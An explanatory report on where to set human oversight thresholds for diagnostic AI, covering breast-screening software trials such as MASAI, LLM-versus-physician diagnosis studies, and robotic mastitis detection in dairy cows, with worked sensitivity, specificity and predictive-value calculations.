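# Human oversight thresholds for AI in medical diagnosis and livestock monitoring

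## What human oversight means and where a threshold can be set

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means supervision by people who are qualified to judge an AI system's output and able to change what is done in response. When AI is used to detect illness in hospital patients or farm animals, a wrong output can be fatal, but doctors and farmers have little time to check every output. An oversight threshold is the level of risk, uncertainty or autonomy above which a person must review or make the decision.

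MASAI, a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden, tested software that examines screening mammograms, which are X-rays used to look for breast cancer before a woman has symptoms. According to Lund University, the software gives each examination a risk score that determines whether one or two radiologists will read it. It also marks findings that look suspicious.

A milking robot records measurements such as the milk's colour, electrical conductivity, temperature and cell count, which *Occurrence, treatment and pathogens involved in mastitis* lists for one German farm. Abnormal readings can put a cow on an alert list for mastitis, an udder inflammation usually caused by infection. On the German farm, a worker then confirmed clinical cases by looking at the first strips of milk. Some robots also divert suspect milk automatically. Farmers who use milking robots have fewer chances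 to notice a sick cow themselves, according to *In-Line Detection of Clinical Mastitis by Identifying Clots in Milk*.

So a radiologist sees a false alarm about the woman before she does, but the farmer may already have lost some milk because of a false alarm about the cow.

### One mammogram under three arrangements

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. MASAI mostly worked this way. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the examinations that the software scored as low or intermediate risk and two read the high-risk ones, so no woman's result depended on software alone. But no one approved the risk scores before they determined how many radiologists read each examination. If the software scored a cancer as low risk, one radiologist read the examination instead of two.

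*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines another version for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI replaces the second of two human readers, so a person still reads every mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements.

The idea of a clinician in the loop comes from engineering. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, doubts that this protects patients as well as its supporters think. In the paper's example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless thyroid cyst where the AI has flagged a likely cancer. Accepting the output may lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it is harder for the clinician, who must write a justification,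 reassure the patient and carry the liability if the software was right.

With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For the mammogram, software would issue the normal results while a radiologist watches the daily figures, perhaps opens a sample of images, and can stop the letters from going out.

Autonomous AI is a system whose output takes effect without a person reviewing that case. Such a system can still have a human on the loop, such as a radiologist who monitors daily figures without looking at individual women's images. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for what it calls autonomous triage, in which its software can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads all remaining examinations. A second program tracks equipment changes and daily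 performance at each site, and returns the site to full human reading when the signals leave set limits.

Vara says that this monitoring provides the continuous human oversight that EU law will require. The claim deserves some caution because Vara is describing its own product. It mostly describes software monitoring other software, and does not say who watches the signals or how fast that person could act. Returning a site to human reading also protects only the women screened afterwards, unless somebody rechecks earlier results for cancers the software reported as normal.

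Autonomous diagnosis has also been tested outside breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and no specialist reviewed its readings at the point of care. The software identified 87.2% of the people it was meant to flag.

These labels describe where a person stands in the process, but give little indication of whether the person can do anything useful there. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for health data specialists, calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and divides it into four loops: the design of a tool, its use with patients, its approval, and its monitoring after deployment. Here, "human in the loop" means only that a person approves outputs case by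 case. A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. Time may be the hardest of these to provide. Screening radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

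### Which tasks, and which cases

"Threshold" can mean a limit on which tasks an AI may do alone, or a cutoff within a permitted task that determines which patients or animals the AI hands over to a person. Handing over a case in this way, usually because the AI is uncertain, is called deferral.

In MASAI, the task limit allowed the software to allocate readers and mark findings, but not to issue a result. The case cutoff was the risk score at which a second radiologist also read the examination. Vara's product has a looser task limit because the software may issue a normal result. Its case cutoff is the score below which a mammogram counts as clearly normal. For the milking robot, the task limit determines whether the machine may only raise an alert or may also divert milk, and the case cutoff determines how abnormal the readings must be before it does either.

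Task limits and cutoffs are usually controlled by different people. The NHS breast screening programme requires two human readers, and no hospital can waive that by adjusting its software. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the national guidelines would have to change first. Regulators think about task limits in terms of risk. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes an FDA proposal for a grid that plots the AI's degree of independence against the consequences of a wrong output. A cutoff, which developers call the operating point, is a setting that a hospital or vendor can change in an afternoon.

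Permission for software to act alone and the threshold for when it may do so only work together. If a regulator lets software report "clearly normal" mammograms, the permission is indefinite until somebody fixes the score that counts as clearly normal. With a generous threshold, most women never have a radiologist look at their images, while a strict one makes so few scans eligible that the permission hardly matters. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes prostate scan software that combines the two. It may rule out disease by itself, but it sends uncertain scans to manual review, and its users must also be able to override it and send a case to a radiologist.

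### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Choosing a cutoff requires some way to count errors. Three measures do most of the work:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly ill patients or animals that a test flags: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of healthy ones that it correctly leaves unflagged: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
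- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives). It depends on how common the condition is.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 98.5% for AI-supported reading in MASAI. These figures are for the software and radiologists together, not the software alone.

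If 6 of 1,000 screened women have cancer and the sensitivity is rounded to 80%, screening finds 0.80 × 6 = 4.8 of the cancers, or about 5, and misses about 1. It also recalls 1.5% of the 994 healthy women for further tests, which is 0.015 × 994 = 14.9, or about 15. Of the roughly 20 women recalled, about 5 have cancer, which gives a positive predictive value of 4.8 / (4.8 + 14.9) = 24%.

The test gives three false alarms for every real one because the disease is rare, not because the test is bad. Healthy women outnumber ill ones by about 165 to 1, so a tiny fraction of the healthy group is still larger than most of the ill group. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, the same test would produce 80 correct alerts and 13 or 14 false ones, so about 86% would be correct. Six cancers per 1,000 women is a little low for MASAI. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found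 6.4 per 1,000, and that another 1.55 per 1,000 surfaced after screening had missed them. At 8 cancers per 1,000, about 30% of recalls would be correct.

Overall accuracy, the number people tend to quote, is nearly useless here. Software that called every mammogram normal would never find a cancer, yet it would be right for 99.4% of women, compared with 98.4% for the test in the example.

Sensitivity depends on who counts as ill. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and found that the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% when they included cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next screen. Many of those later cancers may have been invisible on the original images. When the researchers counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. Anyone comparing two products needs to check first which cancers each study counted.

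### What happens when the cutoff moves

Most of these systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cutoff at which a score triggers an alert. A lower cutoff catches more illness but causes more false alarms. The middle row below is the worked example, and the other two use invented but plausible figures for a stricter and a looser cutoff. All three rows assume 1,000 women, 6 of whom have cancer.

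| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled | Recalls that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 70% | 99.3% | 1.8 | 7 | 38% |
| Worked example | 80% | 98.5% | 1.2 | 15 | 24% |
| Looser | 90% | 95% | 0.6 | 50 | 10% |

Going from the strictest row to the loosest prevents about one missed cancer per thousand women and recalls 43 more healthy women. Statistics can't settle whether that is a good trade, because it depends on how bad each error is. Once someone has put a number on the harm of each error, a formula can turn those numbers into a cutoff.

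Kelly and colleagues had to change their AI's cutoff while testing it at two London screening services, where its output didn't affect anyone's care. At the original cutoff, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had chosen that cutoff using scans from around 2016, and by 2023 the machines, the readers' habits and the mix of cases had all changed. After about two weeks the team made the cutoff stricter, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The target was to stay within two percentage points of the first reader, who now recalled 4.7% at both services. One service just about met the target, but the AI's rate at the other was still more than five points above the first reader's.

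The team relied on the recall rate because it had no better measure. A false alarm shows up within weeks, when further tests find nothing, but a missed cancer may take years to surface. A service that tunes its cutoff on recalls alone can see false alarms fall without knowing whether it is missing more cancers.

Mastitis detectors show the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The best combined performance in *Application of precision livestock farming* was a sensitivity of 82% to 95% with a specificity of 93% to 95%. Where specificity reached 99.8%, sensitivity was only 38% to 53%. The detectors may have differed in design as well as in cutoff, but a farmer who wants almost no false alerts should expect to miss many sick cows. False alerts are also a nuisance. In *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System*, Pries, Nankemann and colleagues (2026) followed up 102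 alerts on German farms, of which 40 ended in a diagnosis of clinical mastitis.

### Stakes, reversibility and time

Two systems with identical sensitivity and specificity can still need very different oversight, because the measures count errors without weighing them.

A woman recalled by mistake suffers anxiety and sometimes an invasive procedure, but further tests usually correct the error. A missed cancer keeps growing, and in Britain the next routine screening invitation comes three years later. This is a reason to oversee software that issues normal results more strictly than software that only recalls women, even though "normal" is the right answer for nearly everyone. On a farm, diverting milk by mistake costs money but does little other harm. Treating a healthy cow is worse, and *A Literature Review of Modeling Approaches Applied to Data Collected* lists overtreatment among the risks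 of false mastitis alerts.

The time left to intervene also matters. FDA official Heather Agler, in slides for a military health conference, warns that a machine's error may take effect before the user can interrupt it (Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*).

Her examples of autonomous devices include insulin pumps that adjust their own dose and implanted heart devices that detect and correct an abnormal rhythm. Putting a human in the loop of the heart device would not be sensible, because the patient might die waiting for approval. Human control has to come earlier, through testing and limits on what the device can do.

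Screening is at the other extreme. In London, Kelly and colleagues' AI typically finished its reading about 18 minutes after the mammogram, and the first human reading came about two days later. For a disease the programme screens for every three years, a two-day wait for a second opinion is easy to accept.

AMIA's rule is that greater potential harm calls for more human oversight, with the heaviest regulatory scrutiny for fully autonomous systems. That seems right for scrutiny, but the rule fails if oversight means a person approving each case. The heart device has the highest potential for harm, and waiting for approval would only delay its response.

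### Image readers and language models

Two kinds of diagnostic AI run through the evidence, and thresholds fit one of them much better than the other.

A single-task image reader takes one kind of picture and answers one question about it. The software in Kelly and colleagues' study accepts four standard mammogram views and returns a decision for the whole case and for each breast, along with the regions that look suspicious. It does not process examinations that have missing views or are of women with breast implants, and those go to human readers. Mastitis detectors are similarly narrow, but they work on sensor readings instead of images. Most of the medical AI that regulators have seen is a single-task image reader or close to it. Radiology accounts for 76.5% of 1,430 FDA authorisation records, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology*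 (2026).

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can hold a conversation and reason over clinical notes. A doctor can give it a patient's history and ask what might be wrong, what test to order next, or both. LLMs are a type of generative AI, which the FDA's device centre treats as a separate problem. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such systems accept open-ended inputs, can give different outputs to similar inputs, and make errors that look entirely credible.

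Sensitivity and specificity apply only to questions with a yes or no answer, such as "Does this mammogram show cancer?" For an open question such as "What is wrong with this patient?", researchers who test LLMs have to grade lists of diagnoses or written plans instead. A cutoff is also harder to set for an LLM, which usually answers in prose. An AI that reads images scores every case on the same scale, so a hospital can raise or lower the cutoff. A doctor can ask an LLM for a percentage, but would need separate evidence that the percentage is reliable.

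Task limits are looser for LLMs too, at least in the United States. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Doctors use generative AI anyway, and Toro-Tobon describes the tools in primary care as often general-purpose and unregulated. In those clinics, the doctor using the AI decides what it may do.

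## AI and clinicians compared on recorded and simulated cases

Arguments for letting an AI system decide without a clinician often begin with a study in which the system outscored doctors. Most of these studies use recorded cases, taken from real patients' files, or simulated ones, in which an actor or a computer program plays the patient. Nobody's treatment depends on the answers, so researchers can safely give the same few hundred cases to an AI and to doctors.

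To set an oversight threshold, a hospital needs to know which cases the AI gets wrong and whether a doctor would have got them right, not just whether the AI or doctors performed better overall. If doctors miss the same cases, referring those cases to a doctor helps little.

### Diagnosis from a written record

The best-known recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in April. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series of LLMs. The most realistic one used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a large Boston hospital.

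The o1 model, GPT-4o and two senior doctors in internal medicine each received the patient's record as it stood at three points in the visit, and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each point. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. A list passed if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Moment in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
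|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 gave a passing diagnosis for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission the gap had shrunk to two patients and was no longer statistically significant. The model's lead was therefore largest when the record contained the least information, which is also when a wrong diagnosis is hardest to catch. The grading was fairly rough, since the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time.

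A pass meant that the right answer was somewhere on a list of five. That is a fair test of a second opinion, because a doctor can read the list and choose, but it is too lenient for autonomous AI, which has to act on one answer. In another of the experiments, the researchers gave o1-preview, an early version of o1, 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published for teaching. The correct diagnosis appeared on the model's list in 78.3% of cases but came first in only 52%.

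On some of the other tests, o1-preview scored far higher than doctors. In five cases about what to do next for a patient, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians using conventional resources. In six older diagnostic cases, the medians were 97% and 74%, but the difference estimated by the statistical model ranged from zero to 41 points, and six cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The physicians' scores in both experiments came from earlier studies.

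All six experiments supplied only text. In a teaching case, a doctor who already knows the answer has chosen which symptoms to include. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may overstate how well AI would do on messier material. The emergency records are better evidence because the researchers used them unaltered. However, a triage note comes from somebody who has looked at the patient, and the two physicians in the test could not do so. This put them at a disadvantage because they would normally assess the patient's colour, breathing and distress, which the model could not have used anyway.

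The researchers also describe the emergency experiment as a proof of concept, because emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and where to send them before anyone knows the diagnosis. The team's 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the version published in *Science* dropped the word "superhuman".

### Interviewing a simulated patient

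A system that works from a finished record skips much of a doctor's job, which is gathering the information in it. MIRA, an AI agent from Dresden University of Technology that runs on GPT-4o, does some of that work. Kather (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested it in a copy of a hospital record system cut off from live patients. MIRA questions a patient played by another LLM, orders tests, reads the results, gives a diagnosis and writes treatment orders.

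The 574 cases came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one American academic hospital. Physicians worked through 311 of them, one physician per case, with the same simulated patients. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that MIRA's diagnoses were correct 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists.

The paper's supplement reports that MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the specialist alone in 18. Without any human involvement, those 18 patients would have lost a correct diagnosis. Together with the two percentages, these counts mean that both were right in about 225 cases and both wrong in about 20. A reviewer who always knew which of the two to believe would have got 291 of the 311 right, or 94%. That is the highest accuracy a second opinion could produce, and no real reviewer could reach it.

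| Diagnosis | Cases | Only MIRA right | Only the specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Lung embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 |

MIRA's lead over the specialists was 19 percentage points for pneumonia (5 cases in 26), 17 for pancreatitis, 16 for urinary tract infections and 12 for appendicitis. It had almost no lead for lung embolism and none for pancreatic cancer, two of the most dangerous diseases on the list. These results don't fit the account given by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. He says the lead comes mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as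 appendicitis and pancreatitis, and was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections.

None of the differences for a single disease is statistically significant after correction for testing eight diseases at once, so it would be a mistake to use this table to choose which diseases MIRA may handle alone.

The cases were probably easier to diagnose than those in ordinary emergency medicine. Every patient had one of eight diseases and needed admission. The researchers also excluded patients whose first emergency diagnosis was completely different from their final one. They sensibly wanted the record to contain enough evidence of the disease from the start, but this removed many of the patients whose illness first looked like something else. Those are the patients for whom a hospital would most want a safeguard.

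The simulated patient also describes its illness unusually well. A referee for Kather's paper called it a "perfect historian" because its answers come from a discharge summary, which doctors write after making a diagnosis. The team had already tested MIRA on simulated patients who were anxious, convinced that they had cancer, or hard to understand because of a language barrier. After the objection, the team checked whether the simulated patient answered reworded questions consistently, and tried 880 times to trick it into revealing the diagnosis early, without success. These checks rule out crude leaks, but they can't show how well MIRA would handle a patient who forgets to mention an important symptom.

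The doctors may have had the opposite problem. In a separate check, one experienced physician reviewed the full information on 90 of the shared cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. Agreeing with a diagnosis is easier than reaching one, but the gap between this result and the specialists' 78.1% is large. It suggests that at least some of their errors came from having to gather information through a chat window and menus, rather than from failing to recognise the disease.

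If MIRA or a physician ordered a scan that the original patient never had, the simulator returned "N/A". For Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, working on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, an LLM supplies a plausible result instead, according to Kather's team. The team rejected that approach because an invented result has to agree with the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and some of its patients took more than 20 drugs. The drawback of returning "N/A" is that when a result does come back, MIRA or the physician can infer that the original doctors thought the test worth ordering.

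A 2026 study in *Nature* tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google, using the format of a medical school exam, in which actors play patients from detailed scripts. The cases covered five specialties and tested the management of an illness over several visits rather than diagnosis alone. The researchers assigned cases at random and did not tell the graders whether AMIE or a doctor had produced each answer. According to the Science Media Centre reactions, AMIE did as well as a panel of primary care doctors overall, and its plans were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines.

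Actors simulate patients better than chatbots do, but these actors still communicated by text and worked from scripts that already contained the relevant symptoms. Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, points out that real patients may not realise that something they have noticed is a symptom. Xing notes that in an earlier AMIE study with real patients, the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, and that the new paper does not address this.

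### Which doctors, and which models

Whether AI outperforms doctors depends greatly on which doctors it is compared with. The clearest example is a comparison by Julien Anriot and colleagues in Lyon, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. According to Dermatology Times (2026), 652 physicians and three AI systems diagnosed skin lesions from a pool of 1,117 standardised cases, including rare and atypical ones. Each case had ordinary photographs, magnified images of the skin and some information about the patient. Physicians each read 100 cases at a time, chosen at random within categories, according to the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer.

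CasesBlog's *Dermatologists are at their best at 10 years of experience* (2026) gives the accuracy by experience:

| Reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 years' experience | about 68% |
| 3 to 10 years | about 72% |
| More than 10 years | 74.2% |
| Best AI system | 72% |

The experts correctly diagnosed about two more lesions in every hundred than the AI did. That gap is small but real, and in the same table the AI did better than the trainees. The threshold for referring doubtful cases should therefore depend on which clinician would take them. A dermatologist with 15 years' experience is usually a little more accurate than the software, but referring the cases to a first-year trainee may make the decision worse.

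Whether AI did better than dermatologists depended on which system was tested as well as which doctors it was compared with. Two of the three systems were versions of PanDerm, a recent model for skin images, and the third was an older neural network. Every group of human readers did better than the older network, according to HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*.

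MIRA's lead also depended on which doctors it was compared with. The first version of the study used six physicians, four of whom were still in specialist training. After the referees objected, the team recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years' experience. MIRA led the first group by nearly 17 percentage points (87.8% against the 71.1% that The Decoder reports) and the more experienced group by under 10. None of the ten was certified in emergency medicine, because the study took place in Germany, which has no such certification. The two physicians in the Boston comparison were internists, so neither study shows how AI compares with a specialist emergency doctor.

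Doctors in these tests may also have less help than they would at work, where they can look something up or call a colleague, and where several people often handle a hard case on a ward. In the MIRA study, each physician worked through a case alone. The team defends this as realistic for an emergency department, which is fair for the first hour but less so for a week-long admission. The tools allowed also affect performance. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), generalist physicians wrote better plans when they could use any resource, including AI, than when they had only conventional ones.

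The AI systems have changed since most of these tests. Brodeur and colleagues mainly tested o1-preview and noted that newer models had already replaced it. MIRA ran on GPT-4o. Oliver estimates that the work behind both *Nature* papers is about two years old and thinks the same systems may do better if built on newer models, which seems likely. On one of the tests in the AMIE paper, general-purpose models with no clinical training scored about as well as AMIE, so progress in general models may matter more than the systems built around them. Wu and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, in their comparison with physicians.

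The AI scores in the older studies are best read as the minimum current systems would score on the same cases. But better models don't fix the problems with the cases. A stronger model would score higher when questioning the same simulated patient who gives a perfect history, but a hospital would still not know how it handles a confused patient.

### What earns a point

Somebody also has to decide what a good answer is, and several of these studies do so in ways that suit the software.

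The MIRA paper measured whether MIRA and the physicians correctly listed the medicines a patient was taking before admission. Its first version reported 94.6% for MIRA and 5.1% for the doctors. Many of the doctors had written "continue home meds", a normal instruction in an emergency department, and the scoring counted it as listing nothing. A referee complained that the gap measured obedience to a prompt rather than clinical competence. Kather's team replied that it had asked the physicians to prescribe each medicine, but agreed to give credit for the shorthand. Even with that credit, the specialists scored 12.5% in the final paper, against 95.2% for MIRA. This is not good evidence that experienced doctors forget seven of every eight medicines. They probably left a tedious job for later, as they would at work, and software could usefully take over that job.

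The study judged test choices against what the original hospital had done. MIRA ordered about 51% of the blood tests in the record, while the physician groups ordered roughly 28% to 35%. One referee pointed out that an agent could become more accurate just by ordering more tests. The team answered that MIRA's extra tests were all blood tests, which are cheap and do little harm.

The pattern was different for scans. The specialists missed fewer of the scans in the record than MIRA did in 45 patients, and more in 22. But they also ordered more scans that weren't in the record, in 130 patients against 22 for MIRA. MIRA's approach might suit a radiology department short of scanner time, but the specialists' would be better for a patient whose embolism shows up only on a scan. The scores don't show which approach is better overall, because they are measured against the original hospital's choices,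 which weren't necessarily right.

Peter Brodeur, in eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, warns that a model might name the right disease but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient, which diagnostic accuracy does not measure.

The test gave higher scores to plans that followed clinical guidelines, and AMIE's designers had built it to look up guidelines and organise its answers around them. Doctors don't have to work this way. Julie Jacko, a health informatics professor at Edinburgh, calls the comparison "somewhat asymmetric" and observes that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans rather than their clinical correctness. Following guidelines is usually good medicine, but less clearly so for a patient with several diseases whose guidelines conflict.

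### Rare and dangerous misses

Average accuracy counts all errors equally. Suppose two systems each diagnose 1,000 patients and get 880 right. All 120 of the first system's errors delay the right treatment by a day. The second system makes 110 errors of that kind, and its other 10 send patients home with a pulmonary embolism. Both systems are 88% accurate, but hospitals should give the second less autonomy.

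The dermatology study has this weakness because its accuracy measure scores only whether the type of lesion was named correctly. Mistaking a melanoma for a mole lowers the score as much as mistaking one harmless growth for another, so the experts' two-point lead may or may not reflect better detection of cancer.

Brodeur and colleagues examined dangerous diseases separately, measuring the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses that each list included at triage in a set of teaching cases. The median for o1-preview was 92%, but the worst quarter of its answers included 62% or less. The model was not significantly better than senior physicians or trainees, although it had far outscored both on the quality of its written reasoning in the same cases, which shows that well-explained reasoning does not guarantee a complete list. With only 18 answers from the model and about as many from each group of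 doctors, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in either direction.

The researchers tested MIRA's safety separately on 80 cases they built of pneumonia and lung embolism, only some of which needed admission. MIRA never sent home a patient who needed to stay. That is encouraging, but 80 cases is a small number for this purpose. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a test produces no failures in *n* cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Even if all 80 patients had needed admission, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of nearly 4% (3/80). To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 such patients and no misses.

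Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark measures severe harm directly. It uses 100 real questions that doctors at an academic medical centre had sent to specialists in ten fields, including the missing and distracting information found in ordinary practice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do in its case. An AI system's advice could err by including a harmful action or omitting a necessary one.

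In the main analysis, following the advice as written could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37%, so the worst system was safer than no care, but not by a wide margin. It was also more than eight times as likely as the best system to give dangerous advice. The systems with the lowest rates were commercial products for doctors that search medical sources before they answer.

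The researchers also rewrote each case ten ways, changing details that should have made no difference to the advice. Every model did worse on the rewritten versions. This is a problem for oversight thresholds, because two patients with the same illness could get different advice depending on how someone worded the referral.

Leading LLMs working alone beat the 101 generalist physicians in the study, even those with AI help, on a combined score that weights both kinds of error by severity. An LLM can therefore give better advice on average than a generalist and still make a dangerous error in some cases. A hospital deciding whether to require human review has to consider both facts and whether the reviewer would notice the error.

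More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions. A clinician who has to approve the AI's plan wouldn't find a missing test or treatment by checking the listed steps, which would all look reasonable. The clinician would have to work out what the plan should contain before reading it, which takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

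## AI in trials with patients

An AI system that scores well on recorded cases may not improve patients' care. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give the system to some working clinicians and not to others, then follow the patients. In a Swedish trial of software that reads mammograms, radiologists who used it found more cancers with 44% less reading. Clinicians who used an LLM in a Kenyan trial wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not do measurably better.

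### MASAI: one reader or two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how MASAI worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned each new mammogram at four Swedish screening sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the European standard. In the other group, the AI software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.

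One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had a single reader. When the software failed to analyse an examination, two radiologists read it as usual.

The researchers let the radiologists see the score while reading so that it would influence them. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring examinations if they know cancer is rare there, and look harder at high-scoring ones if they know it is common. However, when a cancer gets a wrongly low score, the one radiologist who reads the examination may be less suspicious of it. The software's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologist had looked at the images unaided.

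The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, 655 in all, as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them, overriding about 400 of the warnings. If every score of 10 had led to an automatic recall, 7.2% of women would have come back for further tests instead of 2.1%.

The final results, from Hernström's team and from Gommers and colleagues, cover 105,915 women:

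| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed.

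AI support led to 76 more cancers found at screening and seven more false alarms. The gain in detection grew during the trial. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. By the end of the trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the software and come to trust it more.

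The AI group in MASAI had both the score and the marks, so their effects can't be separated. How much AI raises detection may depend a good deal on where it enters the process. In two earlier studies, from Sweden and Hungary, different software used in different ways raised detection by only 4% to 5%, compared with 29% in MASAI.

### Non-inferiority and the extra cancers

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, such as saving radiologists' time, and the main worry is that it might do harm.

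For AI-supported reading to pass, the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI than without. The observed rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end was just inside the 20% margin, so AI-supported reading passed.

Interval cancers fell from 93 to 82, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance, so a pass does not show that AI reduced them. Lund University's article *AI support in breast cancer screening* has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant, although the panel is enthusiastic about the trial overall.

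Passing the test also doesn't show that the two methods are equal. At the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, the AI group's interval cancer rate would be about 2.08 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 in the control group, or roughly three more cases per 10,000. Many screening programmes would probably accept that risk to nearly halve the reading workload. For a programme that would tolerate an increase of at most 10%, MASAI's results don't rule out a larger one.

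The rise in sensitivity, unlike the fall in interval cancers, was statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. The researchers calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 / (338 + 82) with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) without. Finding more cancers at screening therefore raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

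The two kinds together total 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group. Chance may explain part of the gap of 65. The rest would be cancers that, without AI, would have been found at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a cancer earlier may spare a woman harsher treatment, but finding one that would never have caused trouble, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to treatment she didn't need.

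The details are mostly encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, so they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the low-grade type most associated with overdiagnosis. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive under a microscope. The next screening rounds should help show whether the AI found cancers early. If it did, radiologists should find fewer in the same women later.

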